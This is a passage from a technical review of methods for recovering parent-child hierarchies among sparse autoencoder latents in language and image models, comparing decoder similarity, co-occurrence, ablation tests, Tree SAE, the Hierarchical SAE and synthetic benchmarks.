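Activation similarity alone did better than the two cosines in two settings and almost as well in the third. This favours co-occurrence, but the comparison is uneven because the study had already chosen the pairs for their high decoder similarity, which leaves less variation for that measure to explain. Decoder similarity still added information in the second and third settings, where the full formula made fewer errors than the version with $c$ set to 1. The original plan also included only the rule based on the two cosines, and the study added the others later.

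Agreement at the ablated layer didn't always mean agreement at the output. For one pair, the error was 0.178 at that layer and 0.451 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on a third set of images. The rank correlation between the two errors across pairs was also lower when the ablation was at layer 6, which has more layers after it, than at layer 11 (0.86 compared with 0.98).

These results concern near-copies, which should have nearly the same effects, whereas a parent and child should have different ones. Removing "number" affects many tokens on which "year" is absent, and removing "year" should change more than the model's treatment of numbers in general. The formula gives the same error, $1+r^2$, for a clean pair and a fully absorbed one, because either $c$ or $\rho$ is zero in each case. For a hierarchy, it matters more whether the child's effect includes the parent's.

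#### Adding parent and child directions

The HiPACE study comes closer to answering this question. Zhang and colleagues used families of WordNet nouns, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. They changed Pythia 160M's activations at layer 6 and measured the logit margin in favour of the correct parent category.

| Change to the activation | Median shift in the margin |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
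| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Add a random orthogonal direction | −0.0009 |
| Ablate the parent direction | −0.0086 |

Random directions produced near-zero shifts in the margin, so the size of the change alone does not explain the effect. But the child direction shifted the margin as much as the parent direction did, even on logits for the parent category. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.71 and only the component along the parent direction affected the margin, the child direction should have produced a shift of about 0.037. The directions may have been closer than that, or the rest of the child direction may also have favoured the parent category.

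Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to a subspace shared by the whole family and can't be attributed to a unique parent latent. This supports the assumption behind decoder similarity, that related directions have related effects. It also means that an effect on parent-category words doesn't identify the parent latent.

A sharper test would add only the part of the child direction that is perpendicular to the parent's, and then do the reverse. If the parent's direction alone were responsible, the perpendicular part of the child should have no effect on the margin. The researchers propose this test but did not run it, and they give no confidence intervals for the shifts. Ablation had only about a sixth of the effect of adding the direction. It is better evidence that the model was relying on the direction for that input, because adding a direction shows only that it can influence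 the output.

Another experiment combined stored activations for one to four children of a family and ran the results through the autoencoder. Activation along the parent direction rose with the number of children (rank correlation 0.96 at layer 6), as expected if every child includes some of the parent's direction. Because the combinations were artificial, the result doesn't show how often the corresponding latents fire together in ordinary text.

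#### How the same latent's effects vary

In the linear approximation, the gradient can differ between tokens, so even a single latent's effect may vary. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined how much that effect varies. They used three kinds of dictionary, each with about 65,000 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Whenever a latent fired, they ran the rest of the model once on the full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without that latent, and recorded the difference in the logits. Comparing two reconstructions, instead of comparing one with the original activation, keeps the autoencoder's own error out of the result. They then scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the cosines between all pairs of contexts. For scaled differences $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_n$, the average is

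$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_k$$

The average similarity is 1 if ablation always changes the logits in the same direction and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. If the effect reverses in half of the contexts, the average is slightly negative (−0.14 for eight contexts), even though the effects still lie along one line. The researchers therefore ran further tests for reversals, separate groups of effects and other patterns.

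Few latents had one consistent direction of effect. Latents associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had much more scattered effects. This makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "chair" are the same operation but make different words likely.

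Decoder similarity can't capture how the effect of ablating a latent varies across contexts, because the latent's decoder vector is the same in all of them. Two latents with identical decoder vectors could therefore have different effects simply because they fire on different tokens. A fair comparison of a parent and child has to ablate both on the same tokens, which is possible only where they co-occur. It also has to measure how much each latent's own effect varies, because the effects of a parent and child can't be expected to be more alike than the effects of either one across contexts.

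An absorbed pair may have no shared tokens on which to make this comparison. An experimenter could still add the parent's direction on the child's tokens, as in HiPACE, but this would test the direction rather than the latent's normal behavior.

### Ablating one latent and measuring another

The third test traces an effect from one latent to another in a different part of the model. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran it at large scale on Pythia 160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. Each layer of this model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Part of that output comes from the layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network.

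The researchers trained three dictionaries of 33,024 latents, with 100 latents active per token. The first represents the residual stream after layer 7, the second the MLP output of layer 8, and the third the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a "state" latent from the first dictionary and an "update" latent from the second together predict a "target" latent in the third.

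#### Choosing and testing the triples

Testing every possible triple would have taken too much computation. For each token, the researchers therefore kept the strongest latents and the triples with the largest product of state activation, update activation and change in the target due to the MLP. They also calculated an interaction score:

$$\frac{E[z_t\mid s,u]-E[z_t\mid s]-E[z_t\mid u]+E[z_t]}{\operatorname{std}(z_t)}$$

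Here $z_t$ is the target's activation, and $s$ and $u$ mean that the state and update latents are firing. Suppose the target's average activation is 0.1 overall, 0.3 when the state latent fires, 0.4 when the update latent fires and 1.0 when both do. The numerator is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the target is more active when both fire than the two separate associations would predict.

The researchers set minimum counts for firing and co-occurrence, which reduced about 199 million candidates to 262,735. For each one, they found tokens on which the state and update latents both fired, subtracted the update latent's contribution from the MLP output, and re-encoded the resulting residual stream. They counted an effect as strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

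#### Precise but incomplete predictions from cosine

Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 had strong effects, or 14.5%. The share was much higher when the update and target latents had similar decoder vectors:

| Update-target decoder similarity | Triples tested | Strong effects | Share that were strong | Share of all strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
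| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Any value | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

High decoder similarity is therefore a good sign that ablation will have a strong effect, but most strong effects occur without it. Droste and colleagues emphasise a slightly looser count, which treats a triple as similar if either the state or the update latent resembles the target. Even by that count, 88.0% of the strong triples had both similarities below 0.7, and 62.1% had both below 0.4.

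The broader count also includes 2,321 strong triples in which the researchers ablated the update latent but only the state latent resembled the target. In these cases, the similarity may reflect a concept that persists from one layer to the next rather than the connection being tested.

Part of the reason for the low coverage of strong effects is that decoder similarity compares the wrong pair of vectors for this test. The MLP output goes straight into the residual stream, with no later layer in between. Removing an update latent with activation $f_u$ therefore changes the target's score by

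$$-f_u\,(\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_u)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's encoder vector. This is the same formula as for removing a parent and encoding again, except that the latents now come from different dictionaries. The product can be large even when $\mathbf{d}_u$ and the target's decoder vector are not similar. A comparison of the update latent's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector would be a better test of how much the weights alone can predict, but the study compares only decoder vectors.

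Rare targets also meet the definition of a strong effect more easily. With 100 of 33,024 latents active, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. If it always fires with strength 1, its standard deviation is √(0.003 × 0.997) ≈ 0.055, so an average change of only 0.11 counts as strong. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens at the same strength has a standard deviation of 0.4 and needs a change of 0.8. The 38,125 strong triples may therefore include some in which the target lost only a small part of its usual activation.

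In a smaller experiment, the researchers ablated state latents and measured the effect on the update latents. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% had strong effects, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. Here the ablation's effect passes through part of the model, which is better evidence that one latent influences another through the model's own computation. But the study gives no comparable figure for ordinary pairs or for pairs with high decoder similarity.

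#### Gemma 3 and the effect of preselection

The results for a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, were more favourable to decoder similarity. Using pretrained dictionaries for layers 21 and 22, Droste and colleagues found 231,198 candidate triples and tested the 30,000 with the highest scores, of which 12,139 had strong effects. Both similarities were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these strong triples and below 0.4 in only 18.9%.

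The 30,000 triples with the highest update-target similarity included 68.2% of the strong triples. Selecting the same number by state-target similarity captured only 13.8%. If both selections drew on all 231,198 candidates, choosing at random would have captured about 13%, so state-target similarity was barely better than chance in this test. The update-target result shows that decoder similarity can find most of the known strong effects if the selection is large enough.

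Neither experiment compares decoder similarity fairly with co-occurrence, because the researchers used joint firing to choose every candidate. They didn't test latents with similar decoder vectors that rarely fire together, or a random sample of possible triples. The 70.2% for high decoder similarity is therefore its success rate among triples that had already passed a co-occurrence filter. The researchers also selected triples by how strongly the latents fired and how much the MLP changed the target, so the 14.5% for all candidates is not the success rate of co-occurrence alone.

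The links also differ from those in a feature tree. For example, a state latent for France and an update latent for capital cities might together activate a target latent for Paris. Paris is neither a kind of France nor a kind of capital-city relation, even if removing either latent would stop the target from firing. Conversely, a correct parent and child in the same layer may not causally influence each other, because both latents are read from the same activation.

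### Ablating groups of latents that fire together

Co-occurrence might predict the effects of ablating groups of latents better than those of ablating individual latents. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this across the layers of Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. For each prompt, they selected the five most active latents on every token in each layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. Each remaining connected group was a candidate module.

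Each task combined a concept with a relation, such as "China" with "capital city". The researchers ablated each module and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Usually only two or three modules had a large effect. The researchers then chose which modules represented each concept and relation, based partly on descriptions of the latents and partly on the effects of ablation.

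On a prompt about China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% before ablation. After the China module was ablated, the model's leading answers were capitals of other countries: Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%. When the capital-city module was ablated instead, the leading answers included "the", "China" and "Beijing", each at 12% or less.

They also tried to change the model's answer by ablating one module and amplifying another. For example, replacing the China module with the Nigeria module should make the model answer with Nigeria's capital. The table gives the average success rates.

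| Task | Replace the concept | Replace the relation | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The researchers repeated the country task with only the most influential latent from each module, and the success rates fell to 83%, 83% and 75%. The full modules therefore had more effect than their strongest latents alone, although some of that advantage could come from changing more latents at once. A group of the same size chosen by decoder similarity would be a better comparison, but the main experiments don't include one.

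Deng and colleagues also checked whether ablating a module damaged unrelated abilities. Ablating country modules left accuracy at 100% on questions about other countries and relations, 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Ablating verb modules was less selective, reducing accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. So co-occurrence produced selective modules for some tasks, but not all.

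Because of the link rule, these modules probably contain few parent-child pairs. Suppose a parent fires on six of a prompt's 30 tokens and its child on two of those six. The parent fires every time the child does, but the correlation between their firing patterns is only 0.53, well below the cut-off of 0.9. The rule favours latents that fire on almost exactly the same tokens, such as versions of one concept in successive layers. Those latents may also have similar decoder vectors, in which case the ablation results don't distinguish between the two measures.

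Hoang and colleagues provide a stronger control for firing frequency. They selected latents that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts for a task, and across nearly all of its variations. Any two latents selected for the same task must therefore fire together on at least 80% of the prompts. They ablated all the latents in each set together, then repeated the experiment 20 times with equally large sets of other latents that had similar firing rates and activation strengths.

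Ablating the selected sets had a larger effect than ablating the average control set in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type. On a task in which particular words in the prompt determine a label, ablating nine selected latents from a TopK dictionary reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the control sets reduced it to 93.6% on average. The difference was much smaller on a word-copying task with a ReLU dictionary, where accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected set and 98.3% after ablating the controls.

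If the controls fired at nearly the same rates as the selected latents, they must also have fired together on most prompts. But ablating the controls usually did little damage. A group of latents can therefore fire together often during a task without being important for it.

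## Requiring both measures, and learning the tree during training

A dense latent can have full coverage of unrelated latents, and a clean parent and child can have orthogonal decoder vectors. Cao and colleagues therefore keep coverage and add a reconstruction condition, which compares both decoder vectors with a separate estimate of the child's concept. Their autoencoder, Tree SAE, also learns its parent-child links during training, as does Luo and colleagues' Hierarchical SAE, although the latter places parents and children in separate dictionaries.

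### The reconstruction condition

To estimate the direction of the child's concept, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. If $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the score of a proposed pair is

$$\min\left(\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\;\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\right)$$

Because the score is the smaller of the two cosines, a close match for the child can't make up for a poor match for the parent.

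The numbers and years from earlier show how this differs from comparing the decoder vectors with each other. The activation on a year is $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$, so suppose the probe points in that direction:

| Pair | Decoder similarity | Coverage | Child's cosine with probe | Proposed parent's cosine with probe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean child and its parent | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
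| Clean child and an unrelated dense latent | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully absorbed child and its parent | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two siblings that absorbed the same parent | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have the same decoder similarity and the same coverage, so only the new score distinguishes the real parent from the dense latent. The new score also identifies the absorbed child's parent, but the pair still fails the coverage requirement. Requiring both conditions reduces false links but does not recover the links lost to absorption.

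The condition is compatible with the near-zero cosines that Cao and colleagues found between latents with full coverage. If two decoder vectors have a cosine of $k$, the direction closest to both lies halfway between them, and the highest possible score is $\sqrt{(1+k)/2}$, so perpendicular vectors can score up to 0.71.

A weakness of the method is that the probe might not point along $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. The probe has to separate years from everything else, including other numbers, and $\mathbf{v}$ alone is enough for that. In the toy data, the linear classifier with the widest margin between the two classes points exactly along $\mathbf{v}$, which gives the true parent a score of zero. The difference between the average activation on years and the average on all other tokens has a cosine of 0.62 with $\mathbf{u}$, so a probe close to that direction would work. Whether a correct pair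 passes could therefore depend on how the probe is trained.

In practice, at least some of the probes kept part of the parent's direction, since the time latent was among the best matches for the Monday latent's probe. But the latent for numerical prefixes (4002) matched it even better, so the reconstruction condition alone would have selected the wrong parent.

Cao and colleagues use this case to argue that coverage ensures that the parent is general enough to include the child, and that the reconstruction condition ensures that their meanings are related. But they don't report how often latent 4002 fires on the Monday latent's tokens, so they are assuming that coverage would reject it.

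### How Tree SAE learns its links

Tree SAE divides its dictionary into levels, and each latent can have a parent at any earlier level. For GPT-2 Small, the two-level version has 6,144 latents at the first level and 18,432 at the second. A latent can fire only if its parent and any earlier ancestors also fire. Latents attached directly to the imaginary root do not have this restriction.

The sparsity settings make parents fire more often than children. In the two-level version with an L0 of 32, about 26 first-level latents and six second-level latents fire on each token. The average first-level latent therefore fires on 0.42% of tokens and the average second-level latent on 0.03%, a ratio of 13.

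As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first level alone, the first two levels together, and so on. Cao and colleagues analyse the effect of this loss on a single child concept. Let $a$ be the cosine between the parent's decoder vector and the concept, and let $b$ be the cosine for the child's. If the two decoder vectors are perpendicular, the error is $1-a^2$ with the parent alone and $1-a^2-b^2$ with both. The two-level loss is the sum of these errors:

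| Outcome | $a$ | $b$ | Ordinary loss | Two-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent is unrelated to the concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child contribute equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The parent represents the whole concept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss doesn't favor a related parent over an unrelated one. The two-level loss does, but it is lowest when the parent has taken over the child's concept, and such a pair is no more a hierarchy than an unrelated pair. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this outcome. A parent shared by several children can't represent all of their concepts completely, so sharing should push it towards what those concepts have in common. This argument goes beyond their analysis, which covers only one child.

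The procedure assigns children to parents without using decoder similarity or coverage. Training starts from an initial allocation and periodically moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens. For each possible parent, the procedure adds up the reconstruction loss on the tokens where that parent fires, and gives more children to parents with larger totals. Each new child goes to the parent that would have the highest loss per child after the addition.

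For example, suppose parent A has a total loss of 90, parent B has 40, and there are four children to place. The first two go to A, because 90 and 90/2 = 45 are both above 40. The third goes to B, because 40 is above 90/3 = 30. The fourth goes to A, because 30 is above 40/2 = 20. This places children where the dictionary needs more capacity. The loss and the firing rule then have to make them specialisations of their parents.

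In a four-level dictionary with an L0 of 32, reallocation cut the share of dead latents to almost zero at every level. Without it, 8% of third-level latents were dead. Tree SAEs still have more dead latents than other architectures, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure. They suggest replacing the all-or-nothing firing rule with a softer one.

### Testing the learned pairs

To compare architectures, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequently firing half of each dictionary. They trained a probe for every proposed child and counted a pair as correct if the parent's and child's decoder vectors were both among the five closest to the probe. A randomly chosen latent in a dictionary of 24,576 has a 0.02% chance of being in the top five.

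They compared Tree SAE with TopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. A Matching Pursuit autoencoder chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. For these three, they used masked cosine similarity to propose children. For Tree SAE, they tested the learned links and also used masked cosine similarity to find an equal number of children for each parent.

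Tree SAE had substantially more correct pairs than the other architectures with either method, and its learned links did slightly better than masked cosine similarity. The results appear only in charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. Tree SAE also had more correct pairs than Matryoshka autoencoders when both had about 6,000 or 49,000 latents.

The comparison used the best of the four versions of masked cosine similarity, which ranks pairs in the same order as coverage. The learned links therefore have a small advantage mainly over coverage within the same dictionary. The much larger gap between architectures suggests that how the dictionary is trained matters more than whether the researcher knows the assigned parents.

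A pair that passes this test is related, but the proposed parent may still be wrong. Both the time latent and latent 4002 would pass as parents of the Monday latent. The test also doesn't check whether the parent is more general than the child, so it would accept a near-copy if the method for choosing pairs produced one.

Cao and colleagues also checked that a parent's children differ from one another. In both the two-level and four-level versions, siblings fired together less than 3% of the time on average. This is some evidence that they cover different cases, but the sparsity settings leave them few opportunities to fire together.

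### Training separate dictionaries together

The Hierarchical SAE consists of four autoencoders with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, all trained on the same activations. Each latent can have a parent in the next smaller dictionary. Alongside the usual losses, Luo and colleagues add a term for each parent that has children:

$$\Big\|f_p\,\mathbf{d}_p-\sum_{c}f_c\,\mathbf{d}_c\Big\|_2^2$$

This term is small when the children's combined contribution equals the parent's. With one active child, it expands to

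$$f_p^2+f_c^2-2\,f_p\,f_c\cos(\mathbf{d}_p,\mathbf{d}_c)$$

The last part lowers the loss only when the two latents fire together and have similar decoder vectors. Suppose the child fires with strength 2. If the parent also fires with strength 2 and the cosine between their decoder vectors is 0.8, the penalty is 4 + 4 − 6.4 = 1.6. If the parent is off, the penalty is 4. If both fire with strength 2 but their decoder vectors are perpendicular, it is 8.

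The clean parent and child that Tree SAE allows would therefore receive the highest penalty of the three. In Tree SAE, the parent and child add different parts of the same activation, whereas in the Hierarchical SAE the children are a more detailed substitute for the parent.

To strengthen this substitution, the procedure also randomly replaces about 5% of an autoencoder's latents' contributions with those of their children whenever it reconstructs an activation during training. The reconstruction stays accurate only if the children can take their parent's place.

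Every 5,000 training steps, the procedure matches latents to parents again, leaving the weakest 20% unattached. By default, it compares encoder vectors. As a baseline, Luo and colleagues trained four independent autoencoders of the same sizes and linked their latents by the same rule after training.

They measured coverage and how well the children's activity predicts when their parent fires. The prediction is that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does. The Hamming distance is the number of parent latents for which this prediction is wrong, so lower is better. If the predicted parents are 1, 2 and 3 but parents 2, 3 and 4 fire, the distance is 2.

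| Model and layer | Target L0 | Coverage, trained together | Coverage, linked afterwards | Hamming distance, trained together | Hamming distance, linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 50 | 0.752 | 0.651 | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 50 | 0.769 | 0.662 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 100 | 0.747 | 0.619 | 46.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
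| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 50 | 0.347 | 0.309 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

Joint training improved both measures in every setting. The Hamming distance roughly doubles when L0 doubles, mostly because more latents fire. For joint training at layer 13, the distance relative to L0 is 0.43 at the lower L0 and 0.46 at the higher one.

In the independent dictionaries, a rule that compared only the latents' vectors found Gemma links with an average coverage between 0.62 and 0.73, far above the base rate of a typical latent. So in separate dictionaries, vector similarity often selects pairs that also fire together. But on Qwen, the average coverage was only about 0.3, even with joint training. The average child there fires without its parent about two thirds of the time, and the paper does not explain the difference.

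Some links may also join near-copies rather than parents and children. Each dictionary has twice as many latents as the one before it, and 80% of those latents have a parent, so each possible parent has only 1.6 children on average. In the jointly trained Gemma dictionaries at layer 13, a child fires on average on 43% of its parent's tokens. This figure would be much lower if most parents had many narrow specialisations. Near-copies would raise both this figure and coverage.

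Luo and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method to see how the Hamming distance responded:

| Version | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.3 |
| Without random replacement | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Every latent has a parent | 24.0 |
| Tree fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| Without the parent-child loss | 29.7 |
| Independent dictionaries, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

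The parent-child loss matters most. Luo and colleagues take the binary tree result as a sign that concepts in language models naturally divide into more than two parts, but a difference of 1.5 is slight evidence for that. The full tree result supports leaving some latents unattached, though part of the benefit is automatic, because dropping the weakest fifth of the links would improve almost any average.

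### Why the choice of similarity measure hardly mattered

Luo and colleagues tried three measures for reassigning parents during training: how often two latents fire together, the cosine between their decoder vectors, and the cosine between their encoder vectors. All three produced almost equally consistent trees. This seems to conflict with the Tree SAE finding that latents with full coverage had nearly perpendicular decoder vectors.

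A likely explanation, which neither study tests, is that one method links latents in separate dictionaries and the other links latents within a single dictionary. Each autoencoder in the Hierarchical SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, so a broad latent and its narrower counterpart both have to represent what they share. This makes their vectors similar and causes them to fire on the same tokens. In the earlier toy case with two dictionaries, the cosine was 0.82 and coverage was 1.

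Within a single dictionary, the parent and child contribute to the same reconstruction, so repeating the parent's direction in the child would often be redundant. Their decoder vectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular even when the parent fires whenever the child does. This also explains why encoder similarity can work for the Hierarchical SAE. Separate autoencoders don't have to divide an activation between parent and child, so their encoders are less likely to point away from each other.

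The parent-child loss probably also contributes. Once a latent has a parent, training makes the two more alike in direction and firing, so a link chosen by one measure soon scores better on the others.

The three measures may have produced different trees, even though the trees were equally consistent. The comparison uses the Hamming distance of each finished tree, and two trees can have the same distance while giving many latents different parents. Counting the latents that had the same parent in all three trees would show how far the measures agree on individual links.

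### How much of the improvement is built in

Both studies partly evaluate their autoencoders on what the autoencoders were trained to do. The Hierarchical SAE is trained to minimise the difference between a parent's contribution and its children's, and the main tests measure whether parents and children fire together. The independent dictionaries had no such training. The increase in coverage from 0.662 to 0.769 therefore shows that the loss works as intended, but not that the new links are closer to the language model's own organisation.

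Tree SAE has a similar problem. Its firing rule guarantees full coverage for the assigned pairs, and its loss encourages the parent to match the child's concept. The rule also affects the probe. The child never fires without its parent, so every positive example contains the parent's contribution. This could increase the parent's cosine with the probe even if the connection between the two concepts came from the architecture.

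The test isn't entirely circular, since some assigned pairs fail it. Cao and colleagues list these failures among the method's limitations. But neither study ablated the learned parents and children, so these results don't show whether the links predict effects on the model's output.

Absorption is a more independent check on the Hierarchical SAE because the training doesn't target it directly. With 16,384 latents, joint training halved the absorption score from 0.156 to 0.078, while explained variance hardly changed (71.0% compared with 71.2%). In the smallest dictionary, absorption was slightly higher with joint training, at 0.017 compared with 0.012. These results suggest that the hierarchy improves the larger dictionaries in a way that firing statistics alone don't capture.

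Luo and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to check 5,000 linked pairs of latents. For each latent, they gave it the ten passages with the strongest activations and five others sampled in proportion to activation strength. They then asked whether one latent's concept was a subset or more specific version of the other's. The answer was "yes" more often for links from the Hierarchical SAE than for links between independent dictionaries.

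This judgement doesn't depend on the training loss, but the judge isn't asked which latent should be the parent, so a link that points the wrong way could pass. The comparison also has no control group of random pairs, siblings or near-copies, which leaves it unclear how readily the judge says yes to latents that are merely related.

### Comparing hierarchies with a human taxonomy

Grandien and colleagues developed tests that don't require a known tree and applied them to autoencoders trained on three image encoders. They measure how specific a latent is by how similar the images that activate it are to each other. For example, a latent for tennis rackets should respond to a more uniform set of images than a latent for tennis. A link passes the abstractness test if the child's images are more alike than the parent's.

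They checked this test on the human-made hierarchy of classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. About 94% of its links passed. The typical images of sibling classes were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.86. These results validate the tests, but they did not check whether the learned trees match ImageNet's.

The clearest warning for methods that impose a tree comes from H-SAE, a different architecture from the one by Luo and colleagues. It has a fixed structure of 361 parents with 16 children each. Parents and children fired together consistently, but almost none of the links passed the abstractness test. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to it and one had no recognisable theme. High coverage that comes from the architecture is therefore weak evidence of a meaningful hierarchy. Tree SAE's additional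 loss is meant to prevent this failure, but Grandien and colleagues did not test Tree SAE.

A Matryoshka autoencoder with nested sparsity levels produced much deeper graphs than the others. On CLIP, 1,147 of its 3,341 linked latents were at the third level or below. However, many latents may be redundant, since around 1,700 had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Depth alone is therefore a poor measure of how much structure a tree contains.

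Coverage also doesn't detect partial absorption. In every architecture, many parents stayed active but fired more weakly when their children fired more strongly, which is what partial absorption would produce.

Grandien and colleagues repeated the analysis with graphs built from masked cosine similarity instead of conditional firing probabilities. These graphs had lower coverage, as expected, since the original method selects links by a version of coverage. Parents' activations were also less consistent with their children's. For the Matching Pursuit autoencoder on CLIP, masked cosine similarity produced a graph of about 500 latents, where the original method had found no links. But average coverage in that graph was only 0.12, and only 3% of its links passed the abstractness test.

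### Synthetic data with a known tree

Synthetic data lets researchers know every feature's correct parent in advance. The standard dataset in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belong to 128 trees in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. Siblings in these trees are never active together, and a child's activation strength rises and falls with its parent's.

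The benchmark trains autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features. It matches each latent to the feature with the closest direction and uses the F1 score to measure how well the latent detects that feature. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect detector scores 1. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, at about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. Matryoshka autoencoders also did best in a test with deeper trees. Current autoencoders therefore recover individual features imperfectly, even when the data has a simple hierarchy and every feature is a single direction.

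These scores measure single features, not the links between them. *SynthSAEBench* also did not test Tree SAE or the Hierarchical SAE. A researcher could extend the benchmark by matching latents to true features and counting how many learned links join a real parent to its child. The researcher would have to score links separately from missing features, because a dictionary with 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 true features.

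The standard data would favour coverage in such a test. Its feature directions start out random and are then made as close to perpendicular as possible, even between parents and their children, so decoder similarity would find no hierarchy unless absorption or hedging had mixed the directions. The true parents always have full coverage, and the data follows the same firing rule that Tree SAE imposes.

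The ambiguity in the reconstruction condition's probe would also be a problem here. A child feature's own direction is almost perpendicular to its parent's, so the correct parent would fail the condition if the probe recovered the child's direction exactly, but the average activation on the child's tokens contains both directions. Researchers can change any part of the synthetic model, so a fairer comparison would increase the share of the parent's direction in each child's direction and record how often each measure finds the correct parent at each level.
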